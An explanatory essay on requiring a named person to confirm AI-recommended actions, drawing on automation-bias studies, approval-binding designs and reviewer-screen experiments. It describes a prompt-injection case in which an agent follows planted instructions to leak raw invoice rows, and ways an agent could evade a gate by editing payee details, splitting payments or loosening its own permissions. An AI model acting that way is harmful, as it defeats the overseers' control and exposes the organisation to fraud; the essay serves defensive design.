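# Requiring a named person to confirm AI-recommended actions: how it works and whether it improves review

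## What the safeguard is and the error it is meant to prevent

Some organisations let an AI system recommend an action but block the action until a named person confirms it. People who build these workflows call the block a gate. They add it mainly to counter automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Pilots worked with similar arrangements long before anyone applied them to AI. These arrangements matter more now because of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as email, files or payments. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents ask their users for approval as they run, so the person who wanted the work done also has to supervise it.

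Suppose a company uses an AI system to process invoices. A bill arrives from a regular supplier, along with an email giving new bank details. The system matches the bill to an order and recommends paying it to the new account, but the payment waits until a named accounts manager confirms it. She should confirm only if the supplier really has changed banks, because if a fraudster wrote the email, the money will go to the fraudster. She can usually find out by calling the supplier on the phone number the company already has. As the named owner of this payment, she confirms it and is recorded as answerable for it.

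### Automation bias and its two errors

In *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots in computerised cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described the bias as using the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The pilot treats the presence or absence of an alert as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, and stops looking at the instruments.

This produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is carrying out a wrong recommendation, as when the accounts manager confirms the payment to the fraudster. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. If the company's system sends the manager only the payments it marks as unusual, and it fails to mark this one, the money goes to the fraudster without her review.

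Both mistakes can happen outside a cockpit and without AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the faulty accounting software at the UK Post Office, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The people who relied on the software kept accepting its figures despite substantial evidence that the figures were wrong, even though this meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

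Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also names automation bias, requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) observes that the Act names no other psychological bias and that the legislative history does little to explain why. The paper also points out that the duty falls on the company that supplies the system, although the bias occurs in the organisation that uses it.

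### The simulator experiments

Writers on the subject most readily cite an experiment by Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), reported in *Electronic Checklists*. They gave flight crews an engine emergency in a simulator and compared two kinds of electronic checklist with the traditional paper one. The automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the healthy engine, while other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report that 75% of pilots followed the bad advice, while 25% of those using the paper checklist made the same mistake. The 1992 abstract gives no percentages, so these figures are second-hand. Because a quarter of pilots shut down the wrong engine without any automated advice to do so, only the difference between the two groups can be attributed to the automation.

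Mosier and colleagues concluded that a checklist discourages crews from gathering information if it encourages them to read the aircraft's state from the checklist instead of from the instruments. If the accounts manager's screen shows "bank details updated", she faces a similar temptation to treat that line as evidence that the supplier updated them.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors under tighter control. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce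 six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. (The report's discussion puts accuracy with the aid at 65% on these events, but 2.44 misses out of six means 59%, and only that figure matches the overall scores.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. But the aid was right most of the time, so they still gave more correct responses overall (88.67 out of 100, against 83.68), and removing it would have lowered their scores.

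The aid's wrong instructions in this experiment took effect only if a student pressed the button, so the set-up already contained the bare safeguard of requiring a person to act. Acting alone, the aid would have carried out all six wrong instructions. The students stopped about two of them and let the rest through, even though the contradicting evidence was on the same screen and everyone knew it was reliable.

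The participants were students using a joystick, and no real aircraft or money depended on them, so the exact rate will not carry over to an accounts department. But experience does not guarantee safety. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the study of pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

Skitka then tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Showing half of them the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid made no difference to either kind of error. Telling students during training that they must verify each instruction had no clear effect either. They followed 3.31 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.84 after ordinary training, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Explaining the two errors and how people come to make them lowered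 the figure to 2.59, still more than two in five, but did not reduce omission errors. This is mildly encouraging for the AI Act's approach of making overseers aware of the bias, but only as a way to stop them following wrong instructions.

### Why attention moves elsewhere

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, two psychologists who reviewed this research in 2010, explained the bias mainly through attention. An operator usually has several tasks. The automated one seldom goes visibly wrong if she neglects it, but some of the others do, so she shifts her attention to the work she must do by hand. When nothing bad happens, she becomes a little more likely to do the same next time. On this account, a person can even look straight at a gauge that contradicts the automation without taking in what it shows.

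Parasuraman and Manzey attributed the shift to too much trust in the machine. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of Parasuraman and Manzey's review, the bias tends to grow when a machine recommends a specific action instead of only helping with the analysis. This is a concern for approval gates, because they nearly always present a specific action.

Overtrust does not perfectly describe Skitka's students. They followed the aid into error even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was really 94%. What people say about a machine may be a poor guide to how much they rely on it while busy. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias even when people had only one task, such as reading scans for cancer. A busy reviewer is probably at greater risk, but relieving the accounts manager of other work would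 not remove the bias.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias, a difference that matters when designing a gate. In the weak form, the person never consults the contrary evidence. In the strong form, the person sees the evidence and defers to the machine anyway. A pause before payment could plausibly help with the weak form, because it gives the accounts manager a chance to phone the supplier. But it gives her no new information if she has already noticed that the email came from an odd address and confirms because "the system checked it".

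### Active and passive confirmation

A company can give a person control over an AI-recommended action in two ways. Under active confirmation, the action happens only if the person approves it, while under passive confirmation it happens unless the person objects in time. Aviation researchers have older names for these, management by consent and management by exception respectively. In the invoice case, active confirmation holds the payment until the manager presses "confirm". Under passive confirmation, she would get a notice that the payment will go out at five o'clock unless she cancels it.

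When she is off sick, the active gate holds up payment to a genuine supplier, which is a nuisance, but the passive gate lets a payment to a fraudster go through. This is a strong argument for the active gate when an action can't be reversed. The argument is weaker when delay itself does the damage, as when a system proposes to cut off an intruder who is copying files.

An interlock makes active confirmation binding. This is an engineering term for a technical block that makes the next step impossible until a stated condition holds. For example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open, and a railway signaller cannot clear a signal until the points ahead are in the right position. Payment software with an interlock will not release money without the confirmation, whereas a hurried clerk or a badly configured program can ignore a written policy that managers should approve payments.

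The comparison with the oven makes the approval gate look more reliable than it is. The oven's switch detects that the door is closed, which is what protects the cook. The payment gate detects only a button press, while the company's protection comes from the manager's phone call to the supplier, which the software cannot directly detect. An interlock can guarantee that a person confirmed, but not that she checked anything first.

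The gate also requires confirmation only when the system proposes an action, so it can stop mainly commission errors. If the company asks the manager only about payments the system has flagged, she never sees a fraudulent one that it passed as routine. Asking her about every payment would put that one in front of her, but without a warning. Even then, she would not learn about actions the system should have proposed but didn't, such as freezing a supplier's account after a run of suspicious emails. Catching omission errors requires another arrangement, such as having a person sample unflagged cases or watch the underlying records. A manager with a daily queue of confirmations may come to assume that the queue contains all the risks.

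### Counting what the gate stops

Two rates describe how well a reviewer does at the gate. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer stops. The false rejection rate is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer stops. Write $N$ for the number of recommendations, $e$ for the share that are wrong, $c$ for the catch rate and $f$ for the false rejection rate. Then

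$$\text{wrong actions carried out} = N e (1-c), \qquad \text{correct actions stopped} = N(1-e) f.$$

Suppose the invoice system makes 10,000 recommendations in a year, of which 200 (2%) are wrong and 9,800 are correct. If the manager wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones, she stops 490 correct payments, no matter how many of the wrong ones she catches.

| | Wrong payments stopped | Wrong payments made | Correct payments stopped |
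|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Catch rate 20% | 40 | 160 | 490 |
| Catch rate 80% | 160 | 40 | 490 |

Both gates in the table are active and have a named owner, and they would look identical on an organisation chart, but one lets through four times as many wrong payments as the other. At the 80% rate, the company holds up about three good payments for each bad one it stops. At the 20% rate, it holds up about twelve. Whether twelve is too many depends on how much a mistake costs. A firm might accept it for large transfers that a bank cannot recall, but find it excessive for office stationery. In either case, the manager also has to spend time looking at all 10,000 payments.

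Neither rate means much alone. A manager who refuses every payment catches all the wrong ones but also stops all the correct ones. A manager who refuses one payment in five at random catches 20% of the wrong ones and stops 20% of the correct ones, so she is not telling them apart. Skitka's first group of students caught about 35% of the aid's wrong instructions. Their false rejection rate was at most about 6%, because they responded correctly to 83 of the 88 ordinary events and some of the other five responses were presumably slips rather than rejections.

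Algorithm aversion can lead reviewers to reject sound recommendations. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on this tendency to discount a machine's advice after seeing it err, even when the machine outperforms human judgement. An accounts manager who has once paid a fraudster may spend the next month refusing to pay honest suppliers. She would catch a larger share of frauds that month, and a company that counted only the frauds she stopped would think the safeguard had improved.

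People who recommend a named confirmer usually claim both that the confirmation step improves review and that it establishes responsibility. Better review means that the reviewer stops more of the wrong recommendations without stopping too many of the correct ones. Establishing responsibility means that after a bad payment the company can find out who allowed it. Suppose the manager confirms the changed bank details in two seconds, without reading them. Her name is in the record, so the company knows who allowed the payment, but the review has failed. A careful team using a shared login could review well and leave no record of which member approved a payment. People who favor naming someone hope that being answerable also makes that person check harder. Testing this requires experiments on accountability, because a name in a log doesn't show whether it happened.

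## How the gate works, from recommendation to execution

An approval gate has to hold a payment until someone confirms it, then make sure that the confirmation releases only the payment that person saw, and releases it only once. The accounts manager might confirm a payment on Friday afternoon that the software doesn't send until Monday. Over the weekend, a program could alter the account number, a colleague could block the supplier, or an automatic retry could send the money twice.

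The payment moves through these states:

| State | What the software does | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Receives the payment from the AI system and applies a rule to determine whether someone must confirm it | Frozen, or paid without review if the rule allows it |
| Frozen | Stores the exact payee, account, amount and invoice number, and computes a fingerprint of them | Waiting |
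| Waiting | Sends the stored payment to a person with authority to approve it | Confirmed; rejected; frozen again if she edits it; waiting for someone else if she escalates it; expired if nobody answers |
| Confirmed | Checks that nothing relevant has changed and that the confirmation is still valid and unused | Claimed, or void if a check fails |
| Claimed | Marks the confirmation as used, then sends the payment | Paid, failed, or unknown if the bank's reply never arrives |

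The software updates the approval record at every change of state. This record shows who confirmed what, when, and on what information. If the software wrote it only at the end, a crash during the payment could leave no trace of the confirmation.

### From proposal to decision

A payment that the rule exempts never reaches the manager, so the gate depends on that rule. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, published by Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends using fixed logic to decide which actions need confirmation, rather than a language model that has read the same untrusted material as the request. In the invoice case, that material includes the fraudster's email, which could contain a line meant to persuade a model that the payment is routine. The email's wording has no effect on a rule such as "someone must confirm any payment to an account we have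 not used before". As a baseline, AWS suggests letting an agent read data freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter requirements for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders.

The rule also has to check what the agent is about to do, which may differ from what the user asked for. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes software that waits until the agent has written its code, scans the code for sensitive tools, and pauses if it finds one. But an administrator can configure the pause to approve automatically, in which case nobody confirms the action.

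When the rule requires a person's approval, the software pauses the action. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes storing the whole call, including the tool's name, its settings and the actual records they refer to. After approval, the software resumes from this stored copy, because the AI system might prepare a slightly different payment if it had to prepare it again. The agent can do other work while it waits, but that work may change facts that the manager relied on.

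The software then sends the request to the person with authority over that kind of action. If she rejects it, the agent receives her reason and can pass it on to the user. Her rejection should also close the request, because otherwise an agent could keep resubmitting the payment with a new explanation until someone approved it.

### Tying the confirmation to one exact payment

The fingerprint in the table is a digest, a short string that a mathematical function computes from data. The same data always gives the same digest, but changing one digit of an account number gives a completely different one. With a modern function, nobody can in practice construct a second payment with the same digest.

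Let $a$ be the payment the manager confirmed, $a'$ the payment the software is about to make, and $H$ the function that computes digests. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the relevant facts at those two moments, such as whether the supplier is in good standing. The payment should go ahead only if

$$H(a') = H(a), \qquad s' = s, \qquad t < t_{\text{expiry}}, \qquad u = 0,$$

where $t$ is the current time and $u$ is the number of times the software has already used this confirmation. If any of these conditions fails, the manager has not approved this payment, even though she pressed the button.

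*Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty, 2026) describes a gate of this kind for AI agents. A gateway that the agent cannot reach puts each call into a standard form, so that formatting differences do not produce different digests. The gateway builds the approval screen from that form, the user's phone signs the digest, and the gateway runs only the stored call. Because the screen and the payment come from the same copy, the agent cannot show the manager one account and pay another.

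Pollishetty used Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, to prove under three stated assumptions that each approval works only once and only for one exact call. In the accompanying experiments, using a phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the same computer. A company could therefore probably do without the phone, as long as the agent cannot tamper with the confirmation screen.

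### The European model: dynamic linking

Banks in Europe were tying approvals to exact payments years before anyone built gates for AI agents. The European Union's payment services directive, PSD2, requires them to link a customer's approval of a remote electronic payment to a specific amount and payee, which the European Banking Authority explains is called dynamic linking. A general-purpose code would show only that the customer was present. A criminal who controlled the customer's browser could change the account number and use the code to approve the altered payment.

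*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (European Commission, 2018) requires the bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and to generate a code specific to both. The bank may accept that code only once, and any change to the amount or the payee must invalidate it. The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. Otherwise the payer could approve the details on a false display while the code matched a different payment. A recital in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) lets the bank choose the technology, such as one-time passwords or digital signatures.

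The EU is replacing PSD2, but The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* reports that most of the new provisions would not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

Dynamic linking fits the invoice case closely, but it covers only two facts about a payment. It would void the manager's approval if someone changed the amount, but not if the company learned overnight that the supplier's email account had been hacked.

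### When the facts change after approval

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the circumstances around an action. Its system, EffectMatch, ties an approval to its source, the current state of the task, an expiry time and one execution. In the paper's running example, an application approves marking invoice 4711 as paid, and someone then blocks the vendor. The request is unchanged, but the approval is no longer valid because the state of the task has changed.

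Whoever builds the gate has to choose which facts to include in that state. If they include every field in the supplier's file, a corrected postcode will send the payment back to the manager. If they include only the bank account, the gate will not detect that the supplier has been blocked.

EffectMatch also marks the approval as used before it takes any step that could have an effect. If the software sends a payment and crashes before the bank replies, the payment may or may not have gone through. An automatic retry could then pay the supplier twice if the approval were still usable. *Agenra* (2026) describes a language for controlling what agents may do, in which a failed call also uses up its permit. This rule causes delay because someone must find out what happened and approve any new attempt. A bank can reduce the risk of paying twice by accepting a unique reference with each request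 and ignoring repeats.

Zhang and colleagues tested these protections by removing them one at a time. Without the one-use rule, a repeated request produced a second effect in all 20 runs. When they removed the check that the saved result matched the approved one, the software accepted a substitute in all 20 runs, marking the invoice "cancelled" under an approval for "paid". The full system blocked all of these attempts. The results show that each check was needed, but they don't measure how often such faults occur in real companies, because the researchers planted the faults themselves.

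An approved action can also have side effects that no reviewer could predict from the request. Paying the invoice might automatically save the new bank details to the supplier's file, so that later payments also go to the fraudster and look routine. If the database allows it, EffectMatch makes the changes provisionally, compares them with what the application approved, and cancels them if they differ. Once a payment has reached an outside bank, EffectMatch can only check the result and stop any work that depends on it.

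To show why the comparison matters, Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 38 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair came with the same information before execution, but only one had a hidden side effect. The model allowed both cases in eight pairs and held back both in the other 30, so its catch rate and false rejection rate were each 79%. A human reviewer with the same information could not have told the cases apart either.

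### Choices that can undo the interlock

If the software goes ahead when nobody answers, for example by paying a supplier after 24 hours of silence, the confirmation is passive, even if the screen has a confirm button. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the software passes the request to someone else or falls back on a safe action, typically blocking the operation. The confirmation needs a separate time limit, because a manager who confirms a payment on Friday has not necessarily agreed to make it three months later.

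The company should also name deputies in advance. If the manager is on holiday, the software can send the request to a deputy, and then to a director if the deputy does not respond. Each needs authority to approve payments of that size, and the approval record should name whoever confirmed the payment. If the manager lends the deputy her password instead, the record will show the wrong person as the named owner. Using a deputy keeps payments moving, but the review may be less thorough because the deputy may know less about the supplier.

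If the manager corrects the account number, she has created a different payment with a different digest, and her earlier confirmation should not release it. She can confirm the corrected version on the same screen, which need not take much time. But if she writes "use the old account" and the AI system prepares a new payment, she has to confirm that payment too. The risk of executing an unconfirmed action is greater where other software can alter the action between approval and execution. One option in Amazon's agent tools sends the proposed call to the customer's own application, which can modify the call before running it. The application then has to request confirmation again.

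A more serious weakness is that an agent may be able to reach the same result without review. An agent that cannot release a payment to a new account might be able to change the supplier's stored bank details and let the next invoice go through. It might also split one large payment into several that fall below the review threshold. Pollishetty notes that approval cannot stop effects that the existing policy already allows. *Agenra*'s proof that every protected call has a matching permit assumes that all such calls pass through the gate, so anyone who uses the design has to ensure that they do. EffectMatch addresses the problem by listing the routes through which an operation could make lasting changes, and it refuses to run the operation if it finds one that it can neither monitor nor block.

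Emergencies create pressure to bypass the gate, and AWS's guidance gives no procedure for them. Hospitals have a procedure that staff often call "breaking the glass". A clinician who urgently needs a restricted patient record can open it by giving a reason, and someone reviews the access later. In the same way, a company could let a director release one urgent payment without waiting for the manager. The software would still freeze the payment, tie the director's confirmation to it and record the reason. A shared administrator password that releases any payment would bypass the gate.

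The company also has to decide who can declare an emergency. Fraudsters often claim that a payment is urgent, so they would benefit if an email reading "pay today or we stop deliveries" were enough to trigger the override. The director should have evidence of urgency from a source other than the request.

### Two deployed designs

PegasusAI Studio is a web service through which researchers use AI agents to build and run computing jobs on shared machines. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe three levels of autonomy:

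- **Assist:** the agent answers questions and proposes changes, which the user makes.
- **Approve:** the agent makes changes and runs commands, but certain actions need the user's confirmation.
- **Autopilot:** the agent acts without confirmation.

The default level is "Approve", and the developers have not moved any class of action to autopilot. At this level, the agent can read logs and edit files in the user's own project folders without asking. It must ask before it submits a workflow (a set of jobs for the shared machines), even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

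The agent must also ask before it writes anywhere else in the user's home directory. Its permission settings are stored there, so an edit made without asking could loosen them and let the agent bypass the gate. This weakness comes from relying on the agent's built-in permission system. Pollishetty's design avoids it by placing the gate out of the agent's reach.

Every agent runs under the identity of the researcher using it and has no privileges she lacks. She therefore confirms work done for her, whereas the accounts manager reviews a payment on the company's behalf.

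In one case, an agent working on images of the black hole M87 found out why two runs had failed. With the user's approval, it rebuilt the missing software and resubmitted the work. The third run completed all 55 jobs less than an hour after the first failure, so the approvals evidently did not delay the work for long. But the developers chose the case studies, most users so far have been developers or close collaborators, and there was no controlled comparison. The cases therefore cannot show whether requiring confirmation helped users catch more mistakes.

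AWS provides components that a company can use to build its own gate. In one arrangement, the company runs its invoice process on Step Functions, Amazon's service for coordinating the steps of a job. When the process reaches the payment, it pauses and sends an approval application a token, a string that identifies the paused step. The manager sees the request in the application and makes her decision. The application then returns the token with a message of success or failure, and the process continues or takes another path. The manager never handles the token, so the company relies on the application to establish who she is.

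The token ensures that her answer reaches the right paused step. AWS's guidance does not include checking a digest of the payment, so a company that wants the stronger protection has to add that check. Under the guidance, a company should log the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, any escalation, and the times of the request and the response.

### What a correct gate cannot guarantee

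A gate with all these protections will still allow a payment to a fraudster if the manager believes the fraudster's email and confirms without checking. The software uses a digest to check that nobody has altered the account details and makes the payment exactly once, but neither protection detects that the account belongs to the fraudster.

European payments show that much fraud can succeed even when authentication works correctly. In a joint report with the European Central Bank, the EBA (2025) found that strong authentication, which includes dynamic linking for remote payments, remained effective against the types of fraud it was meant to stop. But fraudsters were increasingly manipulating payers into sending the money themselves. Payment Expert (2025) reports that such manipulation made up more than half of the €2.5 billion lost to fraudulent credit transfers in 2024. These figures do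 not isolate dynamic linking or cover AI recommendations specifically, but they illustrate how someone like the accounts manager can genuinely approve a wrong payment.

A gate can add checks of the underlying facts. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer to check the payee's name on euro transfers, according to The Paypers. If the name didn't match, the bank would warn the manager that the new account may not belong to her supplier. The check would not help if the fraudster had opened an account in a convincing name, and she could still ignore a warning.

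The rules for batch payments show most clearly that a person can confirm payments without examining them. A company can approve hundreds of payments with one code, which the bank must link to every payee. Asked whether the payer must therefore be made aware of each payee, the EBA answered in *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* that she should be able to check the list if she wishes. She can approve 300 payments without opening the list, and the code will be valid for all of them.

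## What the reviewer is shown

A gate can hold a fraudulent payment for review and still show the accounts manager nothing that would make her doubt it. If the fraudster's account number appears beside a familiar supplier's name and an amount that matches the order, she has little reason to call the supplier. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human reviewer is not a meaningful control if she receives the wrong evidence or arrives after the change that matters.

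### When the next step looks harmless

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions. It follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks the user for permission to send that file to the auditor.

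That request looks fine because the agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. But the file contains the rows that the user said must not leave. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as sending a file to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself. Checking a digest would not help, because the agent would send the same file that the user approved.

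The fraudulent payment presents the same problem. The account number came from an email, which is suspicious, but a screen that shows only the payee, account and amount omits that fact. Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone.

### Four screens for the same requests

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the approval screen matters by recruiting 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigning 20 to each of four screens. After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests, six legitimate and six unsafe. The 960 decisions covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

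The first screen gave a short description of the action, as a conventional prompt does. The second added the exact details of the call, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of every earlier event. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but showed their combined consequence in one place, with links to the supporting events. For report.csv, it showed that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor.

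| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence linked to evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

From the first screen to the last, the catch rate rose from 45.0% to 75.8%, and the false rejection rate rose from 8.3% to 14.2%. The volunteers refused more requests of both kinds, but the increase was much larger for unsafe requests (about 31 percentage points) than for legitimate ones (about 6). A sensitivity calculation can combine the two changes into one number.

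Most of the improvement came with the extra information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points between the short description and the log. Hossain and colleagues give no interval for that drop, but it is nearly three times as large as the next one, and the groups were the same size, so it is less likely to be due to chance. The third screen added both the instructions and the history, so the study cannot show which helped more.

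Whether organising the information helped is much less certain. The last two screens contained the same facts, and the raw difference between them was 8.3 points. After adjusting for the type of task, its length, the order of the trials and differences between volunteers and scenarios, the researchers estimated a change of −7.9 points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The consequence statement may have prevented many unsafe approvals, had no effect, or done slight harm. The time saving is a little more certain, at about five seconds per decision, with an interval from almost nothing to 11 seconds.

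The researchers did not preregister the study (publicly commit to their analysis in advance), and they call the results exploratory. They also do not report randomly assigning volunteers to screens, so the four groups may have differed from the start.

The consequence statement clearly failed in one type of case, when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the statement, the same number as with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may compress such a chain too much, and that a small diagram or step-by-step derivation might work better.

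Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, far more than an accounts department should expect. If the same rates held for the company with 10,000 payments a year, 200 of them wrong, moving from the first screen to the fourth would stop about 62 more wrong payments, but also about 570 more correct ones. At the median times, the reviewer would spend roughly 47 more hours a year on decisions. That may be worthwhile for large transfers. The rates probably would not hold, though, partly because people pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it.

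### Four principles on the invoice screen

Hossain and colleagues built the fourth screen on four design principles. Here is how a company might apply them to the supplier's new bank account, with invented details:

| Principle | What the manager would see |
|---|---|
| Restate the user's intent | The company's rule, word for word: "Confirm any change of bank details by phone before paying." |
| Bind the review to the exact action | Pay £18,400 to the account ending 4471, as the payment software will send it. |
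| State the combined consequence | This payment would go to an account that the company knows only from Tuesday's email. All 26 earlier payments went to the account ending 9032. |
| Keep every claim checkable | Links to the email with its full sender address and to the payment history. "No call to the supplier on record." |

Because the rule is quoted, the manager doesn't have to remember it. The third row connects the email to the account number, which she would have to do herself if she were reading a log. It leaves her to judge whether the payment is fraudulent. The screen in the study likewise described the effect and left the reviewer to judge whether it broke the user's restriction.

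The note that nobody has phoned the supplier may be the most useful line on the screen. The manager cannot learn from any display who controls the new account, so that call is the check she most needs to make. Leaving the line blank, or filling it with a reassuring default, would hide the fact that nobody has made it.

The experiment supports some of the four principles more strongly than others. The log screen already showed the user's instructions and the exact action, so comparing it with the fourth screen mainly tests the last two principles, and that comparison produced the uncertain result.

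### Who writes the consequence statement

The volunteers saw only correct statements. In real use, software has to work out the consequence, and automation bias could lead the manager to believe a wrong one. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say a further study should show reviewers deliberately wrong statements.

Their design reduces the risk by ignoring the agent's account of what it did. A separate recorder captures each action as it happens, and a tracker follows where the contents of each file came from. Write $L(z)$ for the recorded ancestry of a file $z$. When the agent writes a new file $z'$ from inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the tracker ensures that

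$$L(z') \supseteq L(z_1) \cup \cdots \cup L(z_k).$$

The new file carries the ancestry of everything that went into it, so renaming or copying the invoice rows does not hide their origin. A legitimate summary also comes from the raw rows, so the monitor cannot use ancestry alone to decide whether the agent may send the file. It also compares how the agent derived the file with the user's instructions, then classifies the action as allowed, as a violation, or as unknown if the records are incomplete.

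The monitor identified the violation in 107 of 120 scripted test cases that contained one, missed it in seven and classed six as unknown. It caught 86.2% of the cumulative violations, but only 63.8% when the researchers withheld part of the record. A company whose AI system works across several outside services may well have similar gaps in its records.

The researchers also let the monitor block actions by itself, with two small language models acting as the agents. Runs in which an unsafe action went through fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one model, and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks. These reductions are much larger than any screen achieved, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The results support letting software stop the violations it can identify and sending the manager the unknown cases, with a note of what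 is missing.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

An AI system can also explain its recommendation, for instance by saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the request matches its usual correspondence. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, summarise five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants in all. In those studies, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task independently. They also cite evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

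A reviewer can accept the answer, check it, or redo the task herself. Accepting is always the least work. An explanation that makes checking much easier gives her a realistic alternative, but one that leaves checking as hard as before mainly gives her another reason to accept. The sentence about the supplier's usual correspondence does the latter, because the manager would have to read through old emails to test it, and a fraudster could have imitated them anyway. A link to the phone number already on file makes it easier to do the decisive check, which is calling the supplier.

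Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, tried to make it easier to check the work of agents that browse the web. They manually reviewed 96 recorded tasks and found that a person needed only about a quarter of the agent's steps to verify its answer. The rest were mostly failed attempts and navigation. Their software picks out the relevant web pages and reopens them as live pages, with the agent's searches and filters still in place, so a user who notices that the agent searched the wrong city can correct the search there. In a study with 14 participants, the software reduced the time and perceived effort of checking among tasks that participants completed correctly.

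This software helps after the agent has finished, so a gate would have to show the same evidence earlier. It also found only 86.3% of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence, and it draws only on pages that the agent visited. If the agent never opened the supplier's payment history, a tidy display of what it did open could make the omission harder to notice.

Reviewers may also want to know where a system tends to go wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They asked for insight into the system's abilities and how it made decisions, so that they could direct their effort. The workshops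 did not test whether this information would help them catch more errors.

### Faster checking and false confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a trace, the record of an agent's reasoning and actions. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, and each involved 12 employees of a large technology firm.

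In the first study, participants used the ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. Another participant ordered food through the agent and believed a log entry that listed three items added to the basket, although the browser showed two. If an approval screen repeated the agent's own account, the reviewer would be shown the same mistake.

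The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was tested on different tasks, so the gap is only suggestive. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, just as the invoice system can match a bill to the right order and still use an account number supplied by a fraudster.

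In the third study, the researchers compared the original display with a new one that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links into the full trace. Each participant judged two correct and two wrong answers with each display. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the original. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%. Participants' confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

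The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the catch rate stayed at 54%. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected with the old display but accepted with the new one. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, a company that measured only speed and confidence would have concluded that the new display improved review.

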